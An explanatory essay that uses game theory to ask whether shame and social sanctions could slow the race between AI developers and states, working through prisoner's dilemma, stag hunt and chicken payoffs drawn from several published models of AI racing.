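# Can social pressure slow AI development? Shame, norms and the prisoner's dilemma between developers

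## The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and what a social sanction changes

Companies in several countries are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Many people, including some of the developers, think this work is moving too fast to be safe. One proposal is to slow it through shame, by making advanced AI development disreputable so that researchers leave, recruits stay away and firms lose customers. The usual reply is that competition makes restraint futile. If one developer stops, a rival will continue, and since every developer knows this, they all carry on. People who make this argument often say that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

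Some people in the industry accept this reply. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese report of a story by the American outlet Axios. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development, and they acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down by itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Three days later, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

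Whether restraint is futile depends on what each developer could gain or lose under each combination of choices. Shame can change those gains and losses, so the two sides of the dispute disagree about how large they are, though neither side often gives figures.

### Five games

The simplest version has two players. Each either cooperates by holding back or defects by racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible at some cost in safety. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about. Each player has four possible payoffs: R ("reward") if both cooperate, P ("punishment") if both defect, T ("temptation") if only that player defects, and S ("sucker") if only the other player defects.

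A choice is strictly dominant if it gives a player more than the alternative, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. If both players have a dominant choice, those choices form an equilibrium, but a game can have equilibria even when neither player has one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff order is T > R > P > S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave them the prison story. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better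 by confessing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual confession.

Changing the order of the payoffs gives other games, and four of them matter here.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T, R > P, P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
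| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect, and both prefer it |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a prisoner's dilemma about AI. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with a rival over drones that kill without human confirmation. If both states enforce a strict limit, they keep rough military parity. If both accelerate, they spend heavily on a dangerous arms race. If only one accelerates, it gains a decisive advantage. The benchmark treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. For example, two labs might each be glad to adopt a slow and expensive safety test, provided the other does too. It treats brinkmanship as a game of chicken. Two governments that each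 threaten to deploy an untested military AI unless the other backs down would be playing chicken if the worst outcome for both were that they both deployed.

Each player defects in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, but in deadlock both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Each round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two players who always develop unsafely earn more per round than two who always develop safely. The race becomes a dilemma only because risk accumulates over the rounds. If the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent, both players can expect to earn more in total from mutual safety. Below that level they have no common interest in a pact, and anyone who wanted to slow them would have to appeal to the harm they do to others.

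Harmony lies at the other end. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. In the region they call Safe Harmony, each state considers losing control of the technology so harmful that it pauses in its own interest, even if the rival races.

### What a sanction does to the payoffs

A social sanction is the harm a developer suffers from other people's disapproval, such as losing esteem, recruits, customers or collaborators. Let s be its size, in the same units as the payoffs, and suppose at first that it falls on any developer that races, whatever its rival does. The payoffs for racing then drop from T to T − s and from P to P − s, while R and S stay the same.

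One prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and another has T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the second set to represent the view it opposes, that it is in a nation's interest to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its competitors. The two games look nearly alike, and without a sanction the players behave identically in both.

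| Starting payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Sanction s | T − s | R | P − s | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | Harmony |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Harmony |

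A sanction below 1 changes nobody's choice in either game. Both players still race, and each one's payoff falls by the size of the sanction. A sanction above 2 makes cooperation dominant in both games, so nobody races and nobody incurs the sanction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player then gets 3 instead of 1. A developer in that position can therefore have a selfish reason to welcome a penalty on racing, as long as it also binds the rival. For the same reason, employees can keep working on frontier AI while petitioning for a limit on it without contradicting themselves.

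The two games differ between 1 and 2 because a prisoner's dilemma contains two separate motives for defecting. One is the gain from exploiting a rival who holds back, T − R, and the other is the loss from holding back while the rival races, P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* calls the first "greed" and the second "fear", using both words only for differences in payoff. A sanction on all racing subtracts the same amount from both, so the smaller one reaches zero first.

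In the game that starts from 5, 3, 1, 0, greed is 2 and fear is 1. A sanction of 1.5 outweighs the fear but not the greed, so a firm would stop if its rival races and race if its rival stops. The result is chicken, in which one firm stops and the other races, but the sanction does not determine which. In the game that starts from 4, 3, 2, 0, greed is 1 and fear is 2. The same sanction removes the temptation to exploit a restrained rival, but neither firm is willing to hold back alone, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If greed and fear are equal, a growing sanction turns the prisoner's dilemma directly into harmony, without passing through either game.

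These results depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, and the sizes are guesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their numbers beyond the ranking, and they later revise the ranking until the race becomes a stag hunt. The nature of the prize doesn't settle the matter either. If the winner of the AI race can dominate the loser, T is very high and S very low, so greed and fear both grow.

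The effect of a sanction also depends on when people disapprove. The arithmetic so far assumes that a racer incurs the full sanction even if everyone else is racing too, but people may well blame a firm less for doing what all its competitors do. In the extreme case, the sanction falls only on a lone racer, which lowers T but not P. A sanction above T − R then turns any prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Making it larger never produces harmony, because a player facing a racer still does better by racing. This kind of disapproval might sustain a pause once it existed, but it would do little to start one.

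### When shame reaches only one developer

Shame may affect only one of the players. One firm may recruit from universities where its work is unpopular, while its rival recruits elsewhere or has owners who do not care what outsiders think.

If only firm A feels the sanction in the first game, at s = 2.5, cooperation becomes dominant for A while defection remains dominant for B. A stops in response to moral criticism, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0. B ignores the criticism and carries on, and its payoff rises from 1 to 5. People who call shaming futile or worse have this case in mind.

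B races whatever A does, so A's greed doesn't matter, and A stops if s is greater than its fear, P − S. A sanction of 1.5 is therefore enough to stop A in the first game but not in the second. In the second game, A would hold back if B did, but A knows that B will race, so it races too and accepts the shame, which cuts its payoff from 2 to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general pattern, in which both players defect even if defection is dominant for only one of them, provided that the other knows this and would rather defect than be exploited. One-sided shaming can therefore lower a firm's payoff without changing its conduct.

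Roussel and colleagues find a similar asymmetry that doesn't depend on shame. In the region they call Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Still, the futility argument assumes substitution, a premise its proponents usually leave unstated. After the shaming, only one of the two firms is still racing, so the total pace of development stays the same only if B takes over the work that A gave up, for example by hiring A's staff or buying the computing power A no longer wants. The payoffs do not imply that B will do this. B might even benefit from A's withdrawal because it no longer has to hurry. How far rivals fill the gap is an empirical question, and the answer may be quite different for a scarce specialist than for an ordinary engineer.

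### How much confidence a stag hunt requires

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if all keep to their posts, and any of them may run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) gives each hunter a payoff of 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does, 4 for hunting stag together, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, so it is compatible with self-interest, but each hunter needs some confidence that the other will hunt stag too.

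The amount needed follows from comparing expected payoffs. Let p be the probability, in one player's judgement, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the assurance threshold. In Skyrms's example it is 3 / (1 + 3), or 75 per cent, so a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare. Game theorists call mutual defection "risk-dominant" when the threshold is above one half, which is true exactly when T + P exceeds R + S.

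A social sanction lowers the threshold. Replacing T and P with T − s and P − s in the formula reduces the numerator by s and leaves the denominator unchanged, because s cancels. In the game with starting payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the threshold becomes 2 − s. A developer must be more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate at a sanction of 1.25, more than 50 per cent sure at 1.5, and more than 20 per cent sure at 1.8. Within this range, stronger disapproval and better information about the rival can substitute for each other. Pressure that would have no effect on two firms that distrust each other may therefore be enough if they can inspect each other's work.

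In chicken, this reasoning is reversed. When the game starts from payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the sanction is 1.5, a player does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do so. A credible promise of restraint from one firm therefore gives the other a reason to race. Campaigners who secured and publicised a pledge from one lab would help in a stag hunt but quite possibly do harm in chicken.

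Assurance is harder to get with more players. Skyrms credits the observation to David Hume, who wrote that two neighbours may easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people never will. Suppose there are four labs, a single racer spoils the pause for everyone, each lab judges the other three independently, and a lab will pause only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that all its rivals will too. Each lab must then be about 79 per cent sure of each rival, since 0.79 cubed is roughly one half.

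### Repeated play

So far each player has chosen once, but developers choose repeatedly, and a player who expects further rounds can punish a defection by defecting later. The harshest such strategy, grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. Suppose each round is followed by another with fixed probability d. Two players who cooperate throughout expect R / (1 − d) each, while a player who defects against grim trigger gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + dP / (1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), which is 0.5 in both of the prisoner's dilemmas above. A sanction of 0.8 is too small to change either player's choice in a one-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 before the sanction, but in the repeated game it lowers the required d from 0.5 to 0.3.

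Repetition does not make cooperation certain. Under the folk theorem, an indefinitely repeated game has many equilibria, including perpetual defection. In an example from Skyrms, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 0.6 probability of another round, the choice between grim trigger and constant defection is itself a stag hunt. Cooperation also requires that players can see a defection when it happens and do not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. AI may make this last condition harder to meet. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the arrival of AGI as the end of the game, with no later round in which to punish defection.

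### Researchers, firms and states

A "player" can be a researcher, a firm or a state, and the same four payoffs are unlikely to fit all of them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities as participants in one AI coordination problem, but adds that this does not establish that one payoff model fits them all.

Disapproval from friends, colleagues and possible collaborators directly reaches a researcher who is deciding whether to take or keep a job. One resignation among thousands of staff makes almost no difference to the pace of AI, so the remaining reasons to stay are the salary and the interest of the work. Greed and fear are therefore about equal, since both amount to the private value of the job. A sanction greater than that value is enough to make the researcher leave or decline the job, whatever other researchers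 do. However, the employer may be able to fill the post.

Disapproval affects firms mostly indirectly, when recruits ask for more money or customers go elsewhere. If enough researchers refuse to work on a project, their separate refusals add up to a sanction on the firm. The sanction's size depends on how hard the researchers are to replace.

The link is weaker still for states. Roussel and colleagues take a state's interests to be chiefly survival, prosperity and position among other states, though they concede that this is a simplification because a governing party also competes at home to stay in power. The nearest thing among states to a social sanction with real force is probably an economic sanction, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention as a baseline for enforcing an agreement on AGI. A campaign can therefore succeed among firms and fail among states. If disapproval in one country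 stopped every firm there, the firms would have escaped their own dilemma, but their government would be in firm A's position, facing a foreign rival that nobody had shamed.

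## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma? Three one-shot models

Whether a government in that position loses by holding back depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. Game theorists can still work out what the payoffs would be under particular assumptions about the prize, the danger and the rival. Most of their models of AI development are one-shot, meaning each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Three such models, published between 2013 and 2026, give different answers because they differ in a few assumptions.

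### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; Future of Humanity Institute report, 2013; journal article, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

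A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In equilibrium all n teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level, because the safety level is the probability that the AI works. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance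 at a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. The race therefore works like a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of two options. The dilemma disappears once µ reaches 2, because skill then matters so much that lowering safety is not worth the risk.

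Teams may also know their own capability, or everyone's. The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, so at full enmity a leader with a lead of 0.3 runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

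There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When both µ and enmity are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though the race is safer still when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

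The stag hunt and this model involve different kinds of knowledge, so their results about information need not conflict. Hunters need to know what the other will do before they can cooperate, while the teams in this model learn how close their rivals are. Inspectors who check that a lab is keeping to an agreement may well find out both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat confirming a rival's compliance without learning its secrets as an open technical problem.

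Two features of the model limit what we can learn from it about slowing down. Every team has to take part and some team always builds AI, so the only choice is how carefully to build. Also, at full enmity a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success, so a losing team has no reason to prevent one. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be worse than defeat even when the winner takes everything, arguing that a state could lose far more from extinction than it could gain by winning.

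Even so, the model partly counters the claim that removing one developer is pointless. With full enmity, µ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent with five teams to 50 per cent with four. Somebody still wins the race, but the remaining teams skimp less on safety. This result assumes that the departing team's staff do not join a rival and strengthen it.

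### Two countries and a shared cost

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated way of developing AGI. Accelerating shifts resources from reducing risk to gaining speed. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

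The game is symmetric, so one country's four expected payoffs describe it completely. The last two columns use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| One country's position | Expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Both choose baseline (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| Chooses baseline alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

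A country facing a restrained rival gains by accelerating if T > R. Subtracting 0.5A + 0.5B from both sides and moving c to the right gives

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the expected gain from accelerating. In the example, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the cost c is 1, because the gain exceeds it, and a stag hunt if c is 3, because the gain is smaller.

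A country facing an accelerating rival gains P − S by accelerating too, which is again (0.5 − x)(A − B). The cost c does not appear because the country bears it either way, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. A greater danger can make restraint possible, but in this model a country that holds back while its rival races still does worse than if it had raced too.

The assurance threshold is the value of speed divided by the cost, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. Each country needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back if c = 3, but only more than 20 per cent sure if c = 10.

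A social sanction on all racing would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt if it were large enough to remove greed but not fear. Fear equals the value of speed, and greed equals the value of speed minus c, so a sanction that lowers both equally removes greed first. With c = 1, any sanction between 1 and 2 would do this. With c = 3, the game is already a stag hunt, and a sanction of 1 would cut the confidence each country needs from two-thirds to one-third. Chicken, the game in which a publicised pledge can backfire, could arise only if acceleration had a negative cost, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible.

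Sharing the benefits of AGI would have a similar effect. If the country that reached AGI second could expect 7 instead of 2, speed would be worth only 0.75, and the game would be a stag hunt even at c = 1. Neither change would stop AI development, though, because the model is about pacing and has no option to abandon the project. Even when both countries cooperate, they continue baseline development and AGI is certain to arrive.

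Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which defection instead means sabotaging the other country. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### How likely doom has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, does allow both sides to stop. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, so R = 0. If somebody builds it, there is a probability q that the winner loses control of its AI. This outcome, called doom, has the value D, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is negative because the winner dominates the loser. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning.

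A side that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q. This is better than mutual restraint if (1 − q)W > q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. Rearranging gives the condition for a prisoner's dilemma:

q < W / (W + |D|).

Above that threshold the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

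The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that an agreement could not work unless the probability of doom was well above 50 per cent. Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so there would be no chance to retaliate. Under the post's formula, the 50 per cent figure requires doom to be only as bad as winning is good. Because the post sets L = −W, doom would then also be only as bad as losing. This is full enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, meaning that human extinction is no worse than a rival's victory. Some officials might think that way, but anyone who thinks extinction is much worse should put the threshold much lower.

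The post cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have each put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. It concludes that, by the standards of the people who run AI companies, cooperation with China should be feasible in game-theoretic terms. But this depends on the ratio of D to W as well as on q, so an estimate of 10 per cent is compatible with either game. One commenter replied that the winner's prize could be as large as the loss from doom, since it might include control of the resources of the universe or, for an individual leader, escape from death by ageing. For a leader who believed that, the threshold would be near 50 per cent.

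The post also correctly notes that L does not affect the threshold, so fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold comes from comparing T with R, and in neither of those outcomes does the player lose to a rival. But L does affect how confident a player must be that the rival will cooperate. The following payoffs use W = 1, D = −9 and q = 0.2, which is twice the threshold.

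| Payoff | Formula | L = −1 | L = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1 − q)W + qD | −1 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| S | (1 − q)L + qD | −2.6 | −5.8 |
| Assurance threshold | (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) | 44% | 71% |

Both columns are stag hunts. A developer who thinks its rival is as likely to stop as not should stop in the first and race in the second. People who stress the horror of losing are therefore right that it makes restraint harder, but mistaken if they infer that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. They need better evidence about the rival, and the post identifies verification and assurance as the hard part.

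Distrust of a rival's competence has the same effect. The post gives both sides the same q, but a developer may well think itself more careful than its rival. Suppose L = −1 and a developer puts the risk of doom from its own AI at 15 per cent. To hold back, it needs to be 63 per cent sure that an equally careful rival will do the same, but 79 per cent sure if it puts the risk from the rival's AI at 40 per cent. If every lab thinks itself more careful than its rivals, all of them will demand more assurance than they would if they shared the same q.

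A social sanction of size s on building would lower the threshold for doom from W / (W + |D|) to (W − s) / (W + |D|). With W = 1 and D = −9, a sanction equal to half the prize would halve the threshold from 10 to 5 per cent. A sanction that large might be achievable if the prize is a larger share of the software market, but it is hard to imagine disapproval offsetting half of what a state would gain from world domination.

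### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, they would also realize that economic and military predominance was at stake. A country a few months behind might stay behind for ever, so each country would be strongly tempted to break out of any agreement and would expect its rivals to do the same. He also pointed out that states had struggled to honour climate treaties, which he thought a far easier problem.

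Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the position to four premises: AGI is feasible soon; a country that controls it while others do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is racing or probably will. If all four are true, A − B is enormous and x is close to zero, so only an equally large loss could keep the game from being a dilemma.

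Aschenbrenner also argued that the danger itself is a reason to race. A country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend, but a country level with its rival could not. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because a leader in that model takes more precautions the further ahead it is. A weakness of the other two models is that they do not let a country become safer by being ahead, so they leave out the effect Aschenbrenner relies on.

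Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that for the plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. These objections make it doubtful that racing would produce a lead that anyone used in this way, though they do not refute the claim that a lead is useful.

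In their earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing, then revise it in three steps.

| Revision | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning alone is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
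| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They defend the first revision by listing five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving alignment would prevent only the first. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Finding that a model is dangerous does little good if competition keeps developers from stopping. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems.

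For the second revision, they argue that a small lead would probably not bring domination, and that large leads are hard to keep because rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. A very rapid improvement in AI could produce a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of the AI and so fail to dominate anyone. The third revision is based on the view that countries that cooperate could also work together on safety, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war.

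The first revision, lowering P, takes up much of their paper but does not change the game, because it makes a race worse for everyone and leaves each side's best choice the same. The game becomes a stag hunt only because R ends up above T. A supporter of racing could accept all five risks and still hold that leading alone is worth more than a joint pause, and the dilemma would then remain. The table may understate their case, though, because it lowers T only for the doubts about domination. A country that races alone also runs some of the five risks, above all losing control.

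In their reply, they take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that certainty unrealistic because each side's conduct affects the other's. A country that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way, noting that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and that talent still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues were more cautious in October 2026. They wrote that China was not obviously behaving as though it were racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that a consistent racer would not repeatedly loosen controls on chip exports, as Washington had. But they also quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

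In a stag hunt, statements like Trump's do damage without changing any payoff. In the final version of the revised table, holding back is a country's best choice only if it is more than one-third sure that its rival will hold back too. If Chinese officials repeatedly hear that the United States is determined to win, their confidence may fall below one-third, and racing then becomes their best reply even if both countries would prefer to stop.

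### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about the size of the danger relative to the prize. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI is not clearly an arms race because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. In the notation used here, she doubts that T exceeds R, while Aschenbrenner thinks it does. Survey evidence is consistent with both views. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Nobody has comparable data on how presidents or chief executives weigh extinction against losing the race.

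In these models, better safety research can remove a selfish reason to stop racing. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share solutions to the alignment problem, since no state gains if a rival loses control. In the LessWrong model with W = 1 and D = −9, cutting the probability of doom from 20 to 5 per cent would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would then race, but sharing would still be worthwhile because each would have an expected loss of 0.45, compared with 1.8 if both raced at the higher risk.

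It also matters whether rivals agree about the danger. Suppose that in the RAND example the true cost of acceleration is 3, but only one country believes it. The other thinks the cost is 1, so accelerating is its dominant choice. The first country expects this and accelerates too, and each ends up with 3 when both could have had 6. In this game, a campaign to alarm the public and the government could change the outcome only if it succeeded in both countries.

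The RAND model and the LessWrong post also assume, less obviously, that a country makes the world no safer by holding back while its rival races. This is a strong assumption, and much of the pessimism depends on it. In the LessWrong post, doom depends only on whether the winner controls its AI. In the RAND model, one accelerating country does the full harm to both, and a second adds none, so fear persists at any level of danger. Suppose that in the RAND example with c = 3, acceleration by both countries instead lowered each one's payoff by 6. P would then be 0 while S stayed at 1, so a country would hold back even against an accelerating rival.

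The LessWrong post's author concedes a similar point in the comments. If the loser's AI could also escape control, restraint could become the best choice whatever the rival did. Suppose the two AIs fail independently, each with probability 0.2, and either failure means doom. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, the payoff for mutual racing falls to −3.24, below the −2.6 for holding back alone, so the game is harmony. With L = −5, it is still a stag hunt. So when a second racer adds to the danger, how bad it is to lose can change the type of game after all.

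The model by Roussel and colleagues also allows for harmony, but for a different reason. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, and would do so safely, so its restraint reduces the overall risk. They assume that a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas predict a race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit, the game is a stag hunt, and above that each state pauses whatever the other does.

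Abraham and colleagues list eleven limits of their own model, including the fixed cost and the shared beliefs. They assume that AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries move at the same time with complete information, and that neither has more to gain or lose than the other. They leave out companies and other states, and they combine the rewards of inventing AGI with those of spreading it through an economy, although China may care more about spreading it. They also note that coming second could be better than coming first.

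One of the eleven bears directly on social pressure. Accelerated development might cause minor accidents, and public backlash might then stall the country that had hurried. This would raise x, the slower country's chance of coming first. With A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1, raising x from 0.25 to 0.4 cuts the value of speed from 2 to 0.8 and turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. If x rose above one half, hurrying would make a country less likely to win, so neither country would have a reason to hurry.

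## Races in which developers can pause and resume

A second game by Abraham and colleagues lets each country respond to the other's earlier choices. In each round, each country chooses the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability d, the round ends without AGI and they choose again. Otherwise, one country reaches AGI first and the game ends. In rounds without AGI, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets R′ if both keep to the baseline and P′ if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets T′.

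Suppose both follow grim trigger, so that a single acceleration starts a permanent race. Restraint then lasts if

c + (R′ − P′)d / (1 − d) > (1 − d)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + d(T′ − P′).

The left-hand side is the loss from a permanent race, which is the shared harm c when AGI arrives plus the lower returns until then. The right-hand side is the gain from cheating, which gives a country a head start of one round. It has a better chance of coming first if AGI arrives in that round, and a higher return if it does not.

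Take the earlier example of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1), and let R′ = 1, P′ = 0.5 and T′ = 1.5. The threat of a race now sustains restraint only if d is above 0.5, so AGI must be less than 50 per cent likely to arrive in any one round. The threat weakens as AGI seems nearer, because a developer that cheats may win before anyone can punish it. A social sanction of 0.5 on racing in each interim round would lower the required d to 0.38.

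Abraham and colleagues' result is sensitive to the interim returns, which they do not estimate. If mutual acceleration returned 1.2 per round instead of 0.5, no value of d would sustain restraint. A return that high seems plausible if faster development brings better products sooner. They also hold d fixed, though they note that AGI may become more likely as research accumulates. If both countries could foresee a round in which restraint would fail, it could fail in the earlier rounds too, as in a game with a known last round.

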